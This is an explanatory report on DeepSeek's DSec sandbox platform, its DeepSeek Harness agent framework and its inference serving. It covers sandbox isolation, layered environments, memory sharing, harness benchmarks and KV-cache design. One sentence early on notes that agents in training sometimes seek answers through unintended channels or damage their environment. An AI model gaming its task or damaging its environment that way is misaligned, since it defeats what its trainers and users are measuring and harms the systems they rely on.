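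| Container | A packaged environment that shares a kernel with its neighbours | Quick to start; at least 3,200 fit on one server | Weakest, because a kernel crash affects the neighbours |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | Slower to start; at least 800 fit on one server | Stronger |
| Full virtual machine | A complete virtual computer that can run any operating system | Usually the slowest and largest | Strong, with its own kernel and virtual devices |

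Function calls suit jobs that run code once and don't need the environment again, such as checking an answer to a programming puzzle. Some function calls also get a share of a GPU so that DeepSeek can time the small routines that GPUs run. An ordinary server prepares the code beforehand, which leaves the GPU free until the code is ready to time. Full virtual machines are for work that needs a particular operating system or realistic graphics, such as using a desktop program or playing a video game.

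The densities in the table imply that a microVM takes up about four times as much room as a container. DeepSeek has seen servers run stably at these densities, and it has also published a lower figure for containers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a server can now hold more than 2,500 containers before the work measurably slows down, up from about 1,000. DeepSeek achieved this by running the containers inside several virtual machines on each server and tying each virtual machine to a group of processor cores and the memory nearest to them.

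This arrangement also makes containers safer, because a command that crashes the kernel brings down the containers in one virtual machine but should leave the rest of the server running. The platform needs this isolation during training because agents sometimes seek answers through unintended channels or damage their environment.

### Environments in layers

An environment has up to three parts, which change at different rates. The base image holds the operating system and programming languages such as Python. The workspace holds the code for the task, here the shop's billing program, and any other software that code needs. Toolkits are the programs the agent works with, such as DeepSeek Harness, and engineers update them frequently. In one week of early 2026, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, and the platform supplied 103 toolkits.

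The conventional method is to pack everything into a single image. Suppose DeepSeek had built one toolkit into all of that week's workspaces this way and then found a fault in it. Engineers would have to rebuild all 102,171 images, which would take 71 days of machine time at a minute each. If the toolkit is a separate layer, they rebuild only that layer, and every new sandbox that uses the toolkit gets the corrected version.

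Updating *k* toolkits across *N* workspaces can take up to *k* × *N* rebuilds with packed images, but only *k* with separate layers. The 102,171 figure is an upper limit, because not every workspace needs every toolkit. Separate layers would save less for updates to a base image. Each base image had about nine workspaces that week, so a typical update would have forced about nine rebuilds with packed images.

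DSec combines the layers with overlayfs, a Linux feature that presents several folders as one. The base image is at the bottom, followed by the workspace, the toolkits and, on top, an empty layer that the agent can write to. When a program opens a file, Linux uses the highest copy in the stack. When the agent corrects the billing program, the new version goes into the top layer and the original stays unchanged underneath, so many sandboxes can share the lower layers.

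DeepSeek considered two simpler methods. The server can attach a shared folder inside the sandbox, but this hides any files already at that location. Some tools also write into their own folders, which fails if the folder is read-only. Alternatively, the server can unpack a compressed archive into each sandbox as it starts. But when thousands of sandboxes start in a burst, each needs the same unpacking, and some may take too long to start.

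To compare its layers with the archive method, DeepSeek prepared the same workspace and toolkits both ways and replaced the model with a recorded sequence of commands, so every run did identical work. The tasks took 79 minutes with archives and 45 minutes with layers. Unpacking the archives also wrote about five and a half times as much data to disk as using layers.

The recorded commands make this a fair comparison of start-up methods. But the test didn't compare layers with packed images, so the saving in rebuilds comes from the arithmetic above, not a measurement.

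Agents also use layers when they prepare training tasks. Once an agent has installed the billing program and checked that it runs, DSec can save the changes as a new environment. A training job can then start thousands of copies without a separate process for building images.

### Loading files only when a program reads them

Layers avoid repeated unpacking, but the server still has to get the files from somewhere. As sandboxes read only a small part of their environments, DSec starts each one before most of its files have arrived. For a container, loading works as follows:

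1. The server copies the environment's index to its own disk. The index lists the names, sizes and locations of the files.
2. The container starts. To the agent, all the files appear to be there.
3. When a program reads a file, the server fetches the relevant data from central storage, along with nearby data that the program is likely to want next.
4. Anything the agent writes goes to the server's own disk.

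The central storage is the Fire-Flyer File System (3FS), which spreads data over many storage servers and presents it as one set of files. DeepSeek developed 3FS and made its code public. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes how the company used 3FS on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Each server could write more than 10 gigabytes a second. Training jobs saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, about every five minutes, so a hardware failure erased at most about five minutes of work.

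3FS moves large blocks of data quickly but handles small, scattered reads and writes poorly. Yang and Li point out in *Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)* that the way the system keeps copies of data favours reading. A program can read from any copy, so the data stays available if a storage server fails. A write has to reach all the copies and may be much slower. 3FS also finds a file by looking up each folder in its path, which is a lot of work for a program that opens hundreds of small files.

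DSec avoids these weaknesses by storing an environment in 3FS as large image files, which the server can fetch in big pieces, and keeping the index and whatever the agent writes on local disks. MicroVMs are harder to support because a writable disk's index is mixed in with its data. For these disks, DSec fetches 256-kilobyte chunks and keeps copies locally in case the microVM needs them again.

DeepSeek's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much this saves. A Python environment takes up 6 gigabytes, and a sandbox reads about 6 per cent of it, or 0.36 gigabytes. At the peak rate of 5,000 new sandboxes a second, copying whole environments would take:

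5,000 × 6 = 30,000 gigabytes a second

Fetching only the parts that programs read would take:

5,000 × 0.36 = 1,800 gigabytes a second

Each storage server has two network connections with a combined speed of about 100 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek would need 300 storage servers running at full speed to load whole environments, but only 18 to load just the parts that sandboxes read. It has "tens" of them. Real demand is probably lower than both estimates, because sandboxes read files over several minutes and servers can reuse some of those files.

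DeepSeek tested on-demand loading with a burst of 8,192 containers on ten servers, using real evaluation tasks and environments of several gigabytes each. It compared fetching data on demand with downloading each whole environment from a remote store and with having every file on the server beforehand. With on-demand loading, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as with the files already on the server. With whole-environment downloads, they took more than 60 minutes, mainly because the downloads delayed container creation during the first 20 minutes.

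The difference in disk traffic was even larger. With all files already in place, the tasks wrote about 600 gigabytes per server. On-demand loading added roughly 100 gigabytes, for a total of about 700, while full downloads added roughly 1,000, for a total of more than 1,600.

The whole job took 35 minutes, including the work inside the sandboxes. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek新论文摊牌DSec* mistakenly gives this as the time it took to start the containers, which would be very slow for a platform that creates thousands of sandboxes a second.

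### Sharing and reclaiming memory

Idle sandboxes keep much of their memory, and microVMs waste memory in two other ways. When a program in a microVM reads a file, the server and the microVM may each keep a copy in memory. If 500 microVMs read the same 200 megabytes of Python files, the microVMs' copies take up 100 gigabytes. A microVM also keeps memory that its programs have finished using, because the server cannot detect that the memory is free.

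DSec avoids the duplicate copies by letting every microVM read the server's copy directly, as though it were part of the microVM's own memory. All 500 microVMs then use the same 200 megabytes. But each microVM's kernel needs a 64-byte record for every 4,096-byte page of a disk it reads this way, so the records take up one sixty-fourth of the disk's size. For a 128-gigabyte disk, they would use 2 gigabytes of the microVM's memory. DeepSeek therefore uses this method for the read-only base images and toolkits, but not for large writable disks.

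DSec also reclaims memory used for the writable disks. A Linux monitoring tool samples which pages of memory programs have touched recently, and the kernel removes file data from memory if it has gone unused for a set time. No data is lost, because a copy remains on disk. The microVM then reports its free memory to the server in larger blocks, which the server can give to other sandboxes.

DeepSeek ran a real agent-training workload with sharing alone, with reclaiming alone, with both and with neither. Sharing alone cut peak memory use by 40.2 per cent. Reclaiming alone left the peak almost unchanged but cut total memory use over the run by 21.2 per cent. The workload used the least memory with both.

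The peak matters more for fitting extra microVMs onto a server, since they all have to fit at the busiest moment. But sharing also raised the highest processor use during the test from 26.5 to 41.4 per cent. DeepSeek suggests that operators short of processor time may prefer reclaiming alone. For DSec, sharing looks worthwhile most of the time, because its sandboxes leave so much of their processor capacity unused.

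### Protecting urgent tasks

Crowded servers are a problem for tasks with a time limit. A chess-playing agent might run out of time because other sandboxes on the same server were busy, and the training program would then score the game as a loss. DSec therefore lets researchers mark some sandboxes as urgent and applies two rules to the rest.

The first rule is that ordinary tasks run only when no urgent task needs the processor. An ordinary task can still slow an urgent one, because a modern processor core can run two tasks at once using the same circuits. The second rule therefore keeps unrelated ordinary tasks off the other half of a core while an urgent task is running.

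DeepSeek tested the rules by running a chess program alongside ordinary work that filled between 10 and 50 per cent of the server's capacity. Without either rule, the extra work at 50 per cent made each step take 45.2 per cent longer. The first rule alone reduced the time by at most 3.4 per cent. With both rules, the slowdown fell to 17.3 per cent.

The remaining delay comes mainly from competition for memory and from processors slowing down when many cores are busy. DeepSeek considers the delay tolerable, but it could be larger in production, since DeepSeek describes its production cluster as close to full and the test stopped at 50 per cent.

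All four mechanisms did well against simpler arrangements, but DeepSeek tested each one separately on a cluster of ten servers. It didn't measure their combined savings or compare DSec with another company's platform. The tests also left out the placement engine, the rented machines and DSec's recovery from interrupted training, which changed a great deal for V4.1.

### What happens when a training job loses its GPUs

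DeepSeek already interrupted jobs routinely before it trained agents on this scale. Its paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* describes a system that moved GPUs between jobs as needs changed. A job received a signal, saved a checkpoint, notified the cluster that it had stopped and later resumed from the checkpoint. DeepSeek credited this system with helping keep 99 per cent of the GPUs in use.

An ordinary training job can resume after an interruption using only a checkpoint and the training data. An agent's unfinished attempt also depends on the state of its sandbox and the agent's progress. Before V4.1, only the sandbox survived an interruption, and DSec relied on its command log to recover.

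Suppose an agent had placed a test order in the shop's database just before the interruption. When the job resumed, the training system might restore the agent to a point before the order and send the command again. Running it again would create a second order, so DSec found the command in its log and returned the recorded result instead. It did the same for later commands until the agent reached the same point as the sandbox.

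When DeepSeek moved the program that directs the agent onto DSec for V4.1, it divided the work between two sandboxes. One contains the agent harness and its tools. The other, called the worker container, manages the attempt and reports to the training program in the same format whichever harness the agent uses. Together they hold the complete state of the attempt, so a returning GPU job can reconnect and continue. This is simpler and probably more reliable, because DeepSeek no longer has to keep a second version of the agent's progress consistent with the sandbox.

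The interruption may also come while the model is writing an answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how the system can stop after any small piece of text and save the model's intermediate results, known as the KV cache, so that the model can later continue from the same point without reprocessing all the earlier text.

If a job has to wait for new GPUs, thousands of idle sandboxes would occupy memory, so the training system has DSec pause them. DSec freezes a container's programs and moves their memory to disk. It saves a microVM's memory and running state in a snapshot, then shuts the microVM down. The next command automatically resumes either type of sandbox, so the agent's software doesn't need to account for the pause.

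Failures in DSec's own services can also damage training. If the service that supplies software packages goes down, an agent may fail a repair it would otherwise have completed, and the training program will count the failure against the model. DeepSeek runs several copies of these services, and the network redirects requests within seconds when one fails. DeepSeek also regularly resets whole clusters to check that it can rebuild the main services from written configuration, without relying on past manual changes.

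### How the paper compares with the job notice

DSec, as the paper describes it, seems less radical than the job notice's call, quoted by 龙, to change the whole system stack. DeepSeek saves memory and protects urgent tasks without changing the Linux kernel. It switched on existing features and connected them to its own control software. To insert layers into containers, it added 30 lines of code to Docker, a widely used program for running containers. The programs that run its virtual machines and the file formats it uses for environments also came from outside DeepSeek.

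DeepSeek itself wrote much of the software that connects these parts, including the placement engine and 3FS. 华尔街见闻 points out that publishing the paper does not make DSec open source, so other developers get a design but no finished platform. They can, however, use 3FS and the storage software for microVMs, which are both public.

The two accounts are compatible if the notice is about future work. The paper describes a platform that already runs, and many of its measurements date from early 2026. 华尔街见闻 reports that an earlier version had passed a first round of review at a computing conference, so the design was probably well established before DeepSeek advertised the posts. DeepSeek may have gained most of what it can from existing Linux features and may now need deeper changes.

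DeepSeek has not announced which parts of DSec the new engineers will change. The limits in the paper suggest some candidates, though this is inference:

- **Storage.** Much of DSec's design exists to keep small reads and writes away from 3FS, and microVMs need a partly separate storage system. Engineers could make 3FS better at small reads or find one system that works for both microVMs and containers.
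- **Virtual machines and kernels.** MicroVMs isolate agents better than containers but take up about four times as much room. Making them smaller would let DeepSeek use them for more tasks. Reducing the records that memory sharing requires would help, and this might mean changing the kernel itself.
- **Scheduling.** Training V4.1 took more sandboxes than one unit can run. Engineers may need better ways to divide jobs among units without letting one experiment disrupt another. They could also make more tasks suitable for rented machines.

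The remaining slowdown of urgent tasks seems a less likely target, given that DeepSeek already finds it acceptable.

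## What does an agent harness do, and how is DeepSeek's built?

DSec provides the environment an agent works in, and the agent harness controls what the model reads there and which of its commands run. DeepSeek's formula, "Model + Harness = Agent", counts everything outside the model as harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six functions: making the results of actions readable, choosing the model's input, directing the sequence of steps, carrying out actions, keeping records, and enforcing limits.

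### One repair, step by step

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent to find out why a 100-yuan order costs 81 yuan instead of 90. The harness repeats the following cycle:

1. It assembles the model's input from the owner's request, some standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the session. The model remembers nothing from its previous run, so it knows only what the harness includes.
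2. The model replies with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it. Here it asks the command line to run a test order.
3. The harness checks the request against the owner's permissions. A test order is harmless. If the model had asked to delete the order records, the harness could refuse or ask the owner first.
4. The harness runs the command, preferably in a sandbox, and collects the result, 81.
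5. It saves the request and the result in the session record.
6. It continues or stops. After a tool call, it returns to the first step with the new result added to the input. If the model replies with an ordinary message instead, such as a report that the bill is now correct, the harness passes that to the owner and stops. It also stops when it reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

A run can end normally without the agent solving its task. *When Agents Fail* tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 on 100 office tasks that each span several simulated days. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, every run ended normally, but the average score was 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, an open-source harness, 88 per cent of runs ended normally and the average score was 70.

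### A harness made of plugins

DeepSeek Harness (DSH) splits this work among about 230 plugins, components that each supply a capability such as a tool or a way of storing files. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) examines the source code of an August version. The main loop, which runs the cycle above, is only 515 lines long. It is also a plugin, so a developer can replace it by changing a configuration file.

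Plugins refer to one another by the service they provide. A plugin that needs storage requests "storage" rather than a particular plugin, so a developer can move the session records to a different database without rewriting the plugins that use them.

As it runs, DSH checks that its session log is complete enough to reconstruct anything the model saw. If a long test result takes up too much of the model's input, DSH can replace it with a shorter version, but the original stays in the log. According to DeepSeek, developers can also use the log to resume a session, replay it or start a second version from an earlier point.

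DSH's sandbox is separate from DSec and uses isolation features of the user's operating system. If those features are unavailable, DSH reports an error instead of running the command without a sandbox. This is a sensible default for software that may run on a computer containing personal files.

Users can also choose how much of DSH to run. Standard mode has all the tools, while minimal mode has only a command line and a file editor. In code mode, the model writes a short program that makes several tool calls in succession. Creator mode lets users build new plugins by describing them.

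### What three harnesses have in common

Dai compared DSH with two other open-source harnesses that started from opposite ideas. LangChain's Deep Agents has many features built in, while Earendil's Pi began with four tools and left users to add the rest. Dai found five features in all three:

- The main loop is small or borrowed. Pi's is 796 lines long, and Deep Agents uses one from another LangChain product.
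- Software adds to the session record instead of overwriting it, though Deep Agents does this only in part.
- The peculiarities of different models are stored as data, apart from the main code.
- The model first sees short descriptions of its skills and loads the full instructions when it needs them.
- Developers have defined places to attach extensions.

The three differ most over sandboxes. DSH includes one, Deep Agents has partial protection, and Pi tells users to provide their own.

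None of them keeps a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. If the shop's accountant wanted proof of what an agent had done to the bills, DSH's log would help, but whoever controlled the computer could have altered it. Dai expects this to matter in fields where people must prove where a result came from.

The study covers only three harnesses at one point in time, and they are not independent, because DSH reuses Pi's software for connecting to different models. Dai worked alone with help from AI agents, reading Deep Agents and Pi line by line but giving DSH only one thorough pass and a trial with two home-made plugins. Readers can easily check the details of DSH's design in the public code, so those details are more reliable than the claim that harnesses in general are converging.

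### Changing parts while the system runs

A harness made of plugins has to handle users adding or removing them during a task. Cui co-wrote a paper on this problem, *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026). The title refers to two requirements. Removing a component should undo everything it changed ("temporal"), and components should respond properly when others they depend on appear or disappear ("spatial").

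Many programs avoid the problem by restarting. In Microsoft's code editor VSCode, 87 of the 100 most popular extensions contain code that the editor cannot unload on its own, so removing one of them requires restarting the process that runs all the extensions. For an agent harness, a restart could interrupt several long tasks. The paper also considers future harnesses that rewrite their own components, where a faulty change could disable the process needed to repair it.

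Undoing a plugin's change is tricky because other plugins may have made changes since. Suppose one plugin adds an "export" button to an empty toolbar and another then adds a "search" button. If the first plugin cleans up by restoring the empty toolbar, it deletes the search button too, so it should remove only its own button.

In mathematical terms, let *s* be the original toolbar, *f* the first plugin's change and *g* the second's. With both buttons in place, the toolbar is *g*(*f*(*s*)). Undoing *f* should leave *g*(*s*), as though the first plugin had never been there. This works if the undo step, *f*⁻¹, gives the same result before or after *g*:

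*f*⁻¹(*g*(*f*(*s*))) = *g*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*s*))) = *g*(*s*)

The paper shows when changes by different components are independent in this way. Its software, Cordis, keeps an undo step for every change a component makes through it. Each component also declares its dependencies. If the shop's database plugin disappears, Cordis deactivates the plugins that depend on it and restarts them when a replacement is available.

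DSH is built on Cordis, so Cui's team is using the method in practice. It cannot undo everything a plugin does, such as sending an email. The paper's case study is of Koishi, a chatbot framework, so it supports the general design but doesn't show how reliably DSH handles such changes.

### How much difference does a harness make?

Dai writes that changing the harness can move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to fifteen points. Dai took the figure from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which took it from Epoch AI's article *Why benchmarking is hard*. Epoch AI reported a difference of up to 15 per cent for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and up to 11 per cent for GPT-5.

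Fifteen points is therefore the larger of two maximums, and both models are now old. Epoch AI also noted that harnesses matter most for weaker models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a different test set because the problems in SWE-bench Verified were increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on them.

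*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* adds a controlled experiment. The team ran three models on 100 of the SWE-bench problems in three versions of a harness, twice each. The basic version had no retries or checks. The improved version shortened the model's input and retried failed tool calls, and the full version also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. The average percentages of problems solved were:

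| Model | Basic | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model in the same harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. This is good evidence that a harness can matter a lot, but weaker evidence that harnesses matter more than models, because the team chose models with similar scores and harnesses that were deliberately very different. Comparing an old, weak model with a new, strong one could easily give the opposite result.

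The best harness also depends on the task. In *When Agents Fail*, the model MiniMax M3 solved 63 per cent of a set of software repairs in OpenCode but only 31 per cent in Codex. On long planning tasks, it scored 87 per cent in Codex and 21 per cent in OpenCode. *A²E* (2026), which compared nine harnesses, also found no overall winner. On two of its task sets, the differences between harnesses were modest with the stronger of two models.

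### How well does DeepSeek Harness perform?

Three independent tests between August and October 2026 included DSH. The broadest is *When Agents Fail*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which paired DSH with the August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each pair attempted every task four times, with these average scores:

| Tasks | DSH with V4-Pro | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
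|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench-45) | 70.6 | 65.6 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Customer services (VitaBench) | 54.1 | 46.6 |
| Long planning tasks (LOCA-Bench) | 73.3 | 76.0 |

DSH and V4-Pro together won two of the four comparisons, a respectable result for a harness only weeks old. But the test doesn't show how much each contributed, because it didn't include DSH with another model or V4-Pro with another harness. GPT-5.5 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

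The other tests suggest that DSH was wasteful in its original settings. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran an early version with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on five coding tasks. They compared the normal settings with four ways of saving money over 75 runs. Every run succeeded, so the test shows differences only in cost. The normal settings cost 27.5 cents a run, and controlling how much the model reasoned cut this by 75 per cent, to 7 cents. The same control saved only about 19 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The saving was larger in DSH mainly because DSH specified heavy reasoning for every ordinary request.

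*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a way to avoid unnecessary calls to the model. If an agent has already decided to run a test after saving a file, the software runs the test as soon as the file is saved, without asking the model again. The researchers tried this on 98 short programming problems from the HumanEval collection, using the same model before and after the change.

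| Harness | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DSH, original | 71.4% | 96,280 |
| DSH, modified | 85.7% | 11,620 |
| Codex, original | 90.8% | 66,720 |
| Codex, modified | 90.8% | 47,020 |

DSH solved 14 more problems with about an eighth of the tokens. Problems this short make little use of a harness's features, so the waste looks larger than it would on a long repair. Even so, DSH clearly had room for improvement.

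DeepSeek's own tests don't establish how good the full product is. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company used DSH's minimal mode for most of its coding tests of V4.1-Flash. It used Claude Code for visual tasks, and also for one security test because it wanted Claude Code's way of shortening long sessions.

### From developer preview to desktop app

DeepSeek released version 0.1 on 13 August for programmers who build harnesses. Version 0.2 followed on 29 September with desktop apps for macOS and Windows. 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness装上桌面* describes its new features, including scheduled tasks, file previews and a page for managing plugins. Users can now ask the harness to analyse a spreadsheet or prepare a presentation as well as write code. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版发布* (2026) reported that DeepSeek still called the product early-stage.

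Use grew quickly after the desktop release. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* gives 271,000 daily users in the week ending 30 September and 1.54 million in the week ending 4 November. These are DeepSeek's own figures and cover only people using its official API. A free credit for desktop users probably contributed to the growth.

Those users used about 92 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60 million each. Usage is this high partly because a harness resends much of the session to the model at every step. In DeepSeek's example of typical agent use, about 98 per cent of the tokens are input that the model has already processed.

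Outside developers had made about 35,000 plugins by November, and DeepSeek was planning an official marketplace, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). The company also intends to improve plugin security, according to 杨's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026). Security matters because a plugin can replace almost any part of DSH, including the sandbox.

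DSH began as an answer to Claude Code, and in June 李 described matching Claude Code as the Harness team's central goal. DSH, Claude Code and Codex all let a model read a project, change its code and run tests. DSH is also a kit for building other harnesses, and people can use it with other companies' models. i-SCOOP reported that it can pass work to Claude Code or Codex if the user has installed them and turned the feature on. DeepSeek still benefits when people choose its own models, and it plans to train future ones to work better in DSH.

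Of the engineers DeepSeek advertised for in September, those working on agent framework components are the most likely to contribute code to DSH. The API engineers would support it too, because its users' requests to DeepSeek's models pass through the API. DSH runs mostly on the user's own computer, so it has needed few servers besides those behind the API. But DeepSeek plans to let people use it remotely, share sessions and work together, which would probably require servers to store sessions and keep devices in sync. That is close to the work of the online services area. The elastic computing engineers would help less directly, by running the sandboxes in which DeepSeek trains its models to use a harness. The Harness team's June openings remain the clearest case of hiring for DSH itself.

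## What does it take to serve DeepSeek's models to users cheaply?

DeepSeek's app has more or less stopped growing in China, while traffic through its API has risen very quickly.

The app's monthly users fell from 129 million in June 2026 to 123 million in September, according to Quest Mobile data reported by 杨 (2026) in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. It was still third, behind Doubao with 419 million and Qwen with 158 million. But the average time each user spent in the app rose by 9.5 per cent from June, to 136.7 minutes in September, slightly more than Doubao's, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Total time in the app therefore rose by about 4 per cent in three months, to an average of about 390,000 people using it at any moment.

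This does not fit well with Cui's statement that the number of users is rising steeply, although Quest Mobile's figures cover only the app in China. DeepSeek also has a large audience on the web. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026) cites a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that put DeepSeek fifth among the world's AI websites.

Cui's claim about requests is much easier to support. Users of DeepSeek Harness alone consumed 92 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in early November. Developers also reach DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models. Zhang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* that an October version of V4.1-Flash processed 56 trillion tokens there in the week of 2 to 8 November. That was 17 per cent more than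 the week before and more than any other model. Some of this work probably ran on other companies' servers, because anyone can download the model and offer it. The OpenRouter total also comes to only 8 trillion tokens a day, less than a tenth of the Harness figure.

### Outages and peak hours

DeepSeek's service fails fairly often. Its status page listed at least ten incidents between January and mid-October. The worst incident of the autumn, on 15 October, disrupted the chat service and the APIs for the Pro and Flash models from 8.11 a.m. to 1.04 p.m. Beijing time. DeepSeek announced at 9.06 that it had found the cause, but it did not finish the repair until 12.49. On 15 September, the website and API were partly unavailable for about three hours.

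Chat and both APIs partly failed again on 3 and 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Applies Fix After Nov. 7 Chat and API Service Disruption* (2026). Two much shorter incidents followed in early December. IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026) records a 14-minute outage of what DeepSeek calls its platform service, and IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 3 December 2026* (2026) records six minutes of slow chat.

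It isn't clear that too many users caused these incidents. People who tried to chat on 7 November saw a notice that the server was busy, but a fault can produce the same notice. DeepSeek did not answer Yicai's question about the cause of the October outage. The slowdown on 3 December began at 6.29 the next morning in Beijing, when demand there is probably low. Whatever starts an incident, a service that takes nearly four hours to repair after the cause is known has a problem with recovery. This is better evidence that DeepSeek needs more engineers for its API and online services than the growth in sandboxes is.

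DeepSeek also tries to move demand to quieter times. On 16 August it introduced what Fortune (2026) described as a more than fourfold price rise at peak hours, and developers have since paid half the peak price at other times. A firm that wants an agent to check thousands of old invoices can therefore halve its bill by running the job overnight. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defined the peak as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays, which is 35 of the week's 168 hours. The October outage covered an entire morning peak.

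The same page listed a limit of 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4-Flash and 500 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek has acknowledged that a shortage of advanced computing power limits how much V4-Pro traffic it can handle, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

### Reading the input and producing the output

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the model processes the input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so a GPU can work on thousands of them in parallel. During decoding, the model then produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

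A model consists of layers, which are successive rounds of calculation. In a conventional design, each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token: a key, which is used to match the token with later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. Later text never changes the keys and values of earlier text, so the software can compute them once and store them in the KV cache.

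Suppose a user sends 10,000 tokens and gets a 500-token answer. Without a cache, the model would process the whole text again for each new token, or about 5.1 million tokens in total. With a cache, it processes about 10,500.

Agents depend on the cache even more, because the harness sends the history of the session again at every step. Suppose the agent repairing the shop's billing program starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over 50 steps the harness sends:

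20,000 + 21,000 + … + 69,000 = 2,225,000 tokens

Only 69,000 of these are new, so if DeepSeek keeps the cache between steps, the model has to process about 3 per cent of its input. DeepSeek's prices suggest roughly how much money this saves. In August, V4-Flash input already in the cache cost about one thirty-first as much as new input, according to rates that the API reseller APIYI (2026) copied from DeepSeek's website.

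The saving is easy to lose. The software can reuse the cache only up to the first difference between the old input and the new one, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If a harness inserted the current time at the top of every request, the model would have to reprocess the entire history.

The cache also takes up a lot of space. While the model is working on a conversation, the cache has to be in the GPU's fast memory, which is expensive and scarce. Between steps, DeepSeek can move it to ordinary memory or solid-state drives (SSDs), but then has to bring it back. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* identifies processing new input, storing caches and moving them as the main obstacles to making the service cheaper.

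### How V4.1-Flash reduces the calculation

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. Each layer contains 384 groups of weights, called experts, and selects six of them for each token. It also has one expert that all tokens share. The model uses 8 billion weights for each token of input and 16 billion for each token of output, while V4-Flash used 13 billion per token for both.

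The new model is therefore cheaper at reading and more expensive at writing. If a request has *i* tokens of new input and *o* tokens of output, the number of weights used, in billions, is roughly:

V4-Flash: 13*i* + 13*o*

V4.1-Flash: 8*i* + 16*o*

V4.1-Flash takes less work to run than before as long as the output is less than about 1.7 times as long as the new input. An agent step that reads 800 tokens of test results and writes a 200-token command takes 26 per cent less work. A one-line question that leads to pages of reasoning may take more. These estimates are rough because they ignore the work of searching the cache.

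The figure for input is lower because most input tokens go through only half the model. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. All input tokens go through the first 20, and the software computes the cached data for the other 20 directly from the result. Only the last 128 input tokens then go through the remaining layers, because those layers also need detailed information about the most recent text. A 10,000-token input therefore requires 202,560 passes through a layer instead of 400,000.

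Running just 128 tokens is a shortcut, because the detailed information about those tokens depends on slightly earlier ones, which depend on earlier ones still, adding another 128 tokens for each layer. An exact result would require running 2,560 tokens through the second half. For a short step with 200 new tokens, that would take at least 55,200 passes, compared with 8,000 to put the new tokens through all 40 layers in the ordinary way. The shortcut takes 6,560. DeepSeek found that it had a negligible effect on the answers, and imitated it during the later stages of training so that the model would adapt to it.

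DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed for decoding. For each new token in a long conversation, the model searches for the 512 most relevant cache entries instead of using the whole cache. In the second half of the model, only the first layer searches the full history, and it selects up to 16,384 candidates for the later layers to search. As a result, a conversation of a million tokens needs only about a quarter more computation per output token than one of 4,000.

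A smaller add-on network also guesses five tokens ahead, and the main model checks several guesses at once. Correct guesses let it produce several tokens with little more computation than one token takes, but checking wrong guesses wastes computation. The software adjusts how many guesses are checked based on the add-on's confidence and how busy the servers are.

### How V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache

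Most of the reduction in cache size comes from sharing. The last 38 of the 40 layers use a global cache, which covers the whole conversation, but only four of them create one. In the first half of the model, three layers each create a cache that the next five layers reuse. In the second half, one cache serves all 20 layers. The three caches in the first half also combine every two tokens into one entry. The model therefore stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. If all 38 layers kept their own caches at the same level of compression, it would store 29.

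The other saving comes from storing numbers less precisely. V4 stored most of its global cache at eight bits per number, and V4.1-Flash uses four. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor. DeepSeek trained the model with this rounding in place and reports only a marginal loss of performance. It kept the local cache, the detailed record of the last 128 tokens, at eight bits because that data is more sensitive to rounding.

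The published settings are enough to reconstruct the size. An entry holds 512 numbers, which take up 256 bytes at four bits each, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors. The key used for searching takes another 68 bytes, making 356 in all:

2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token

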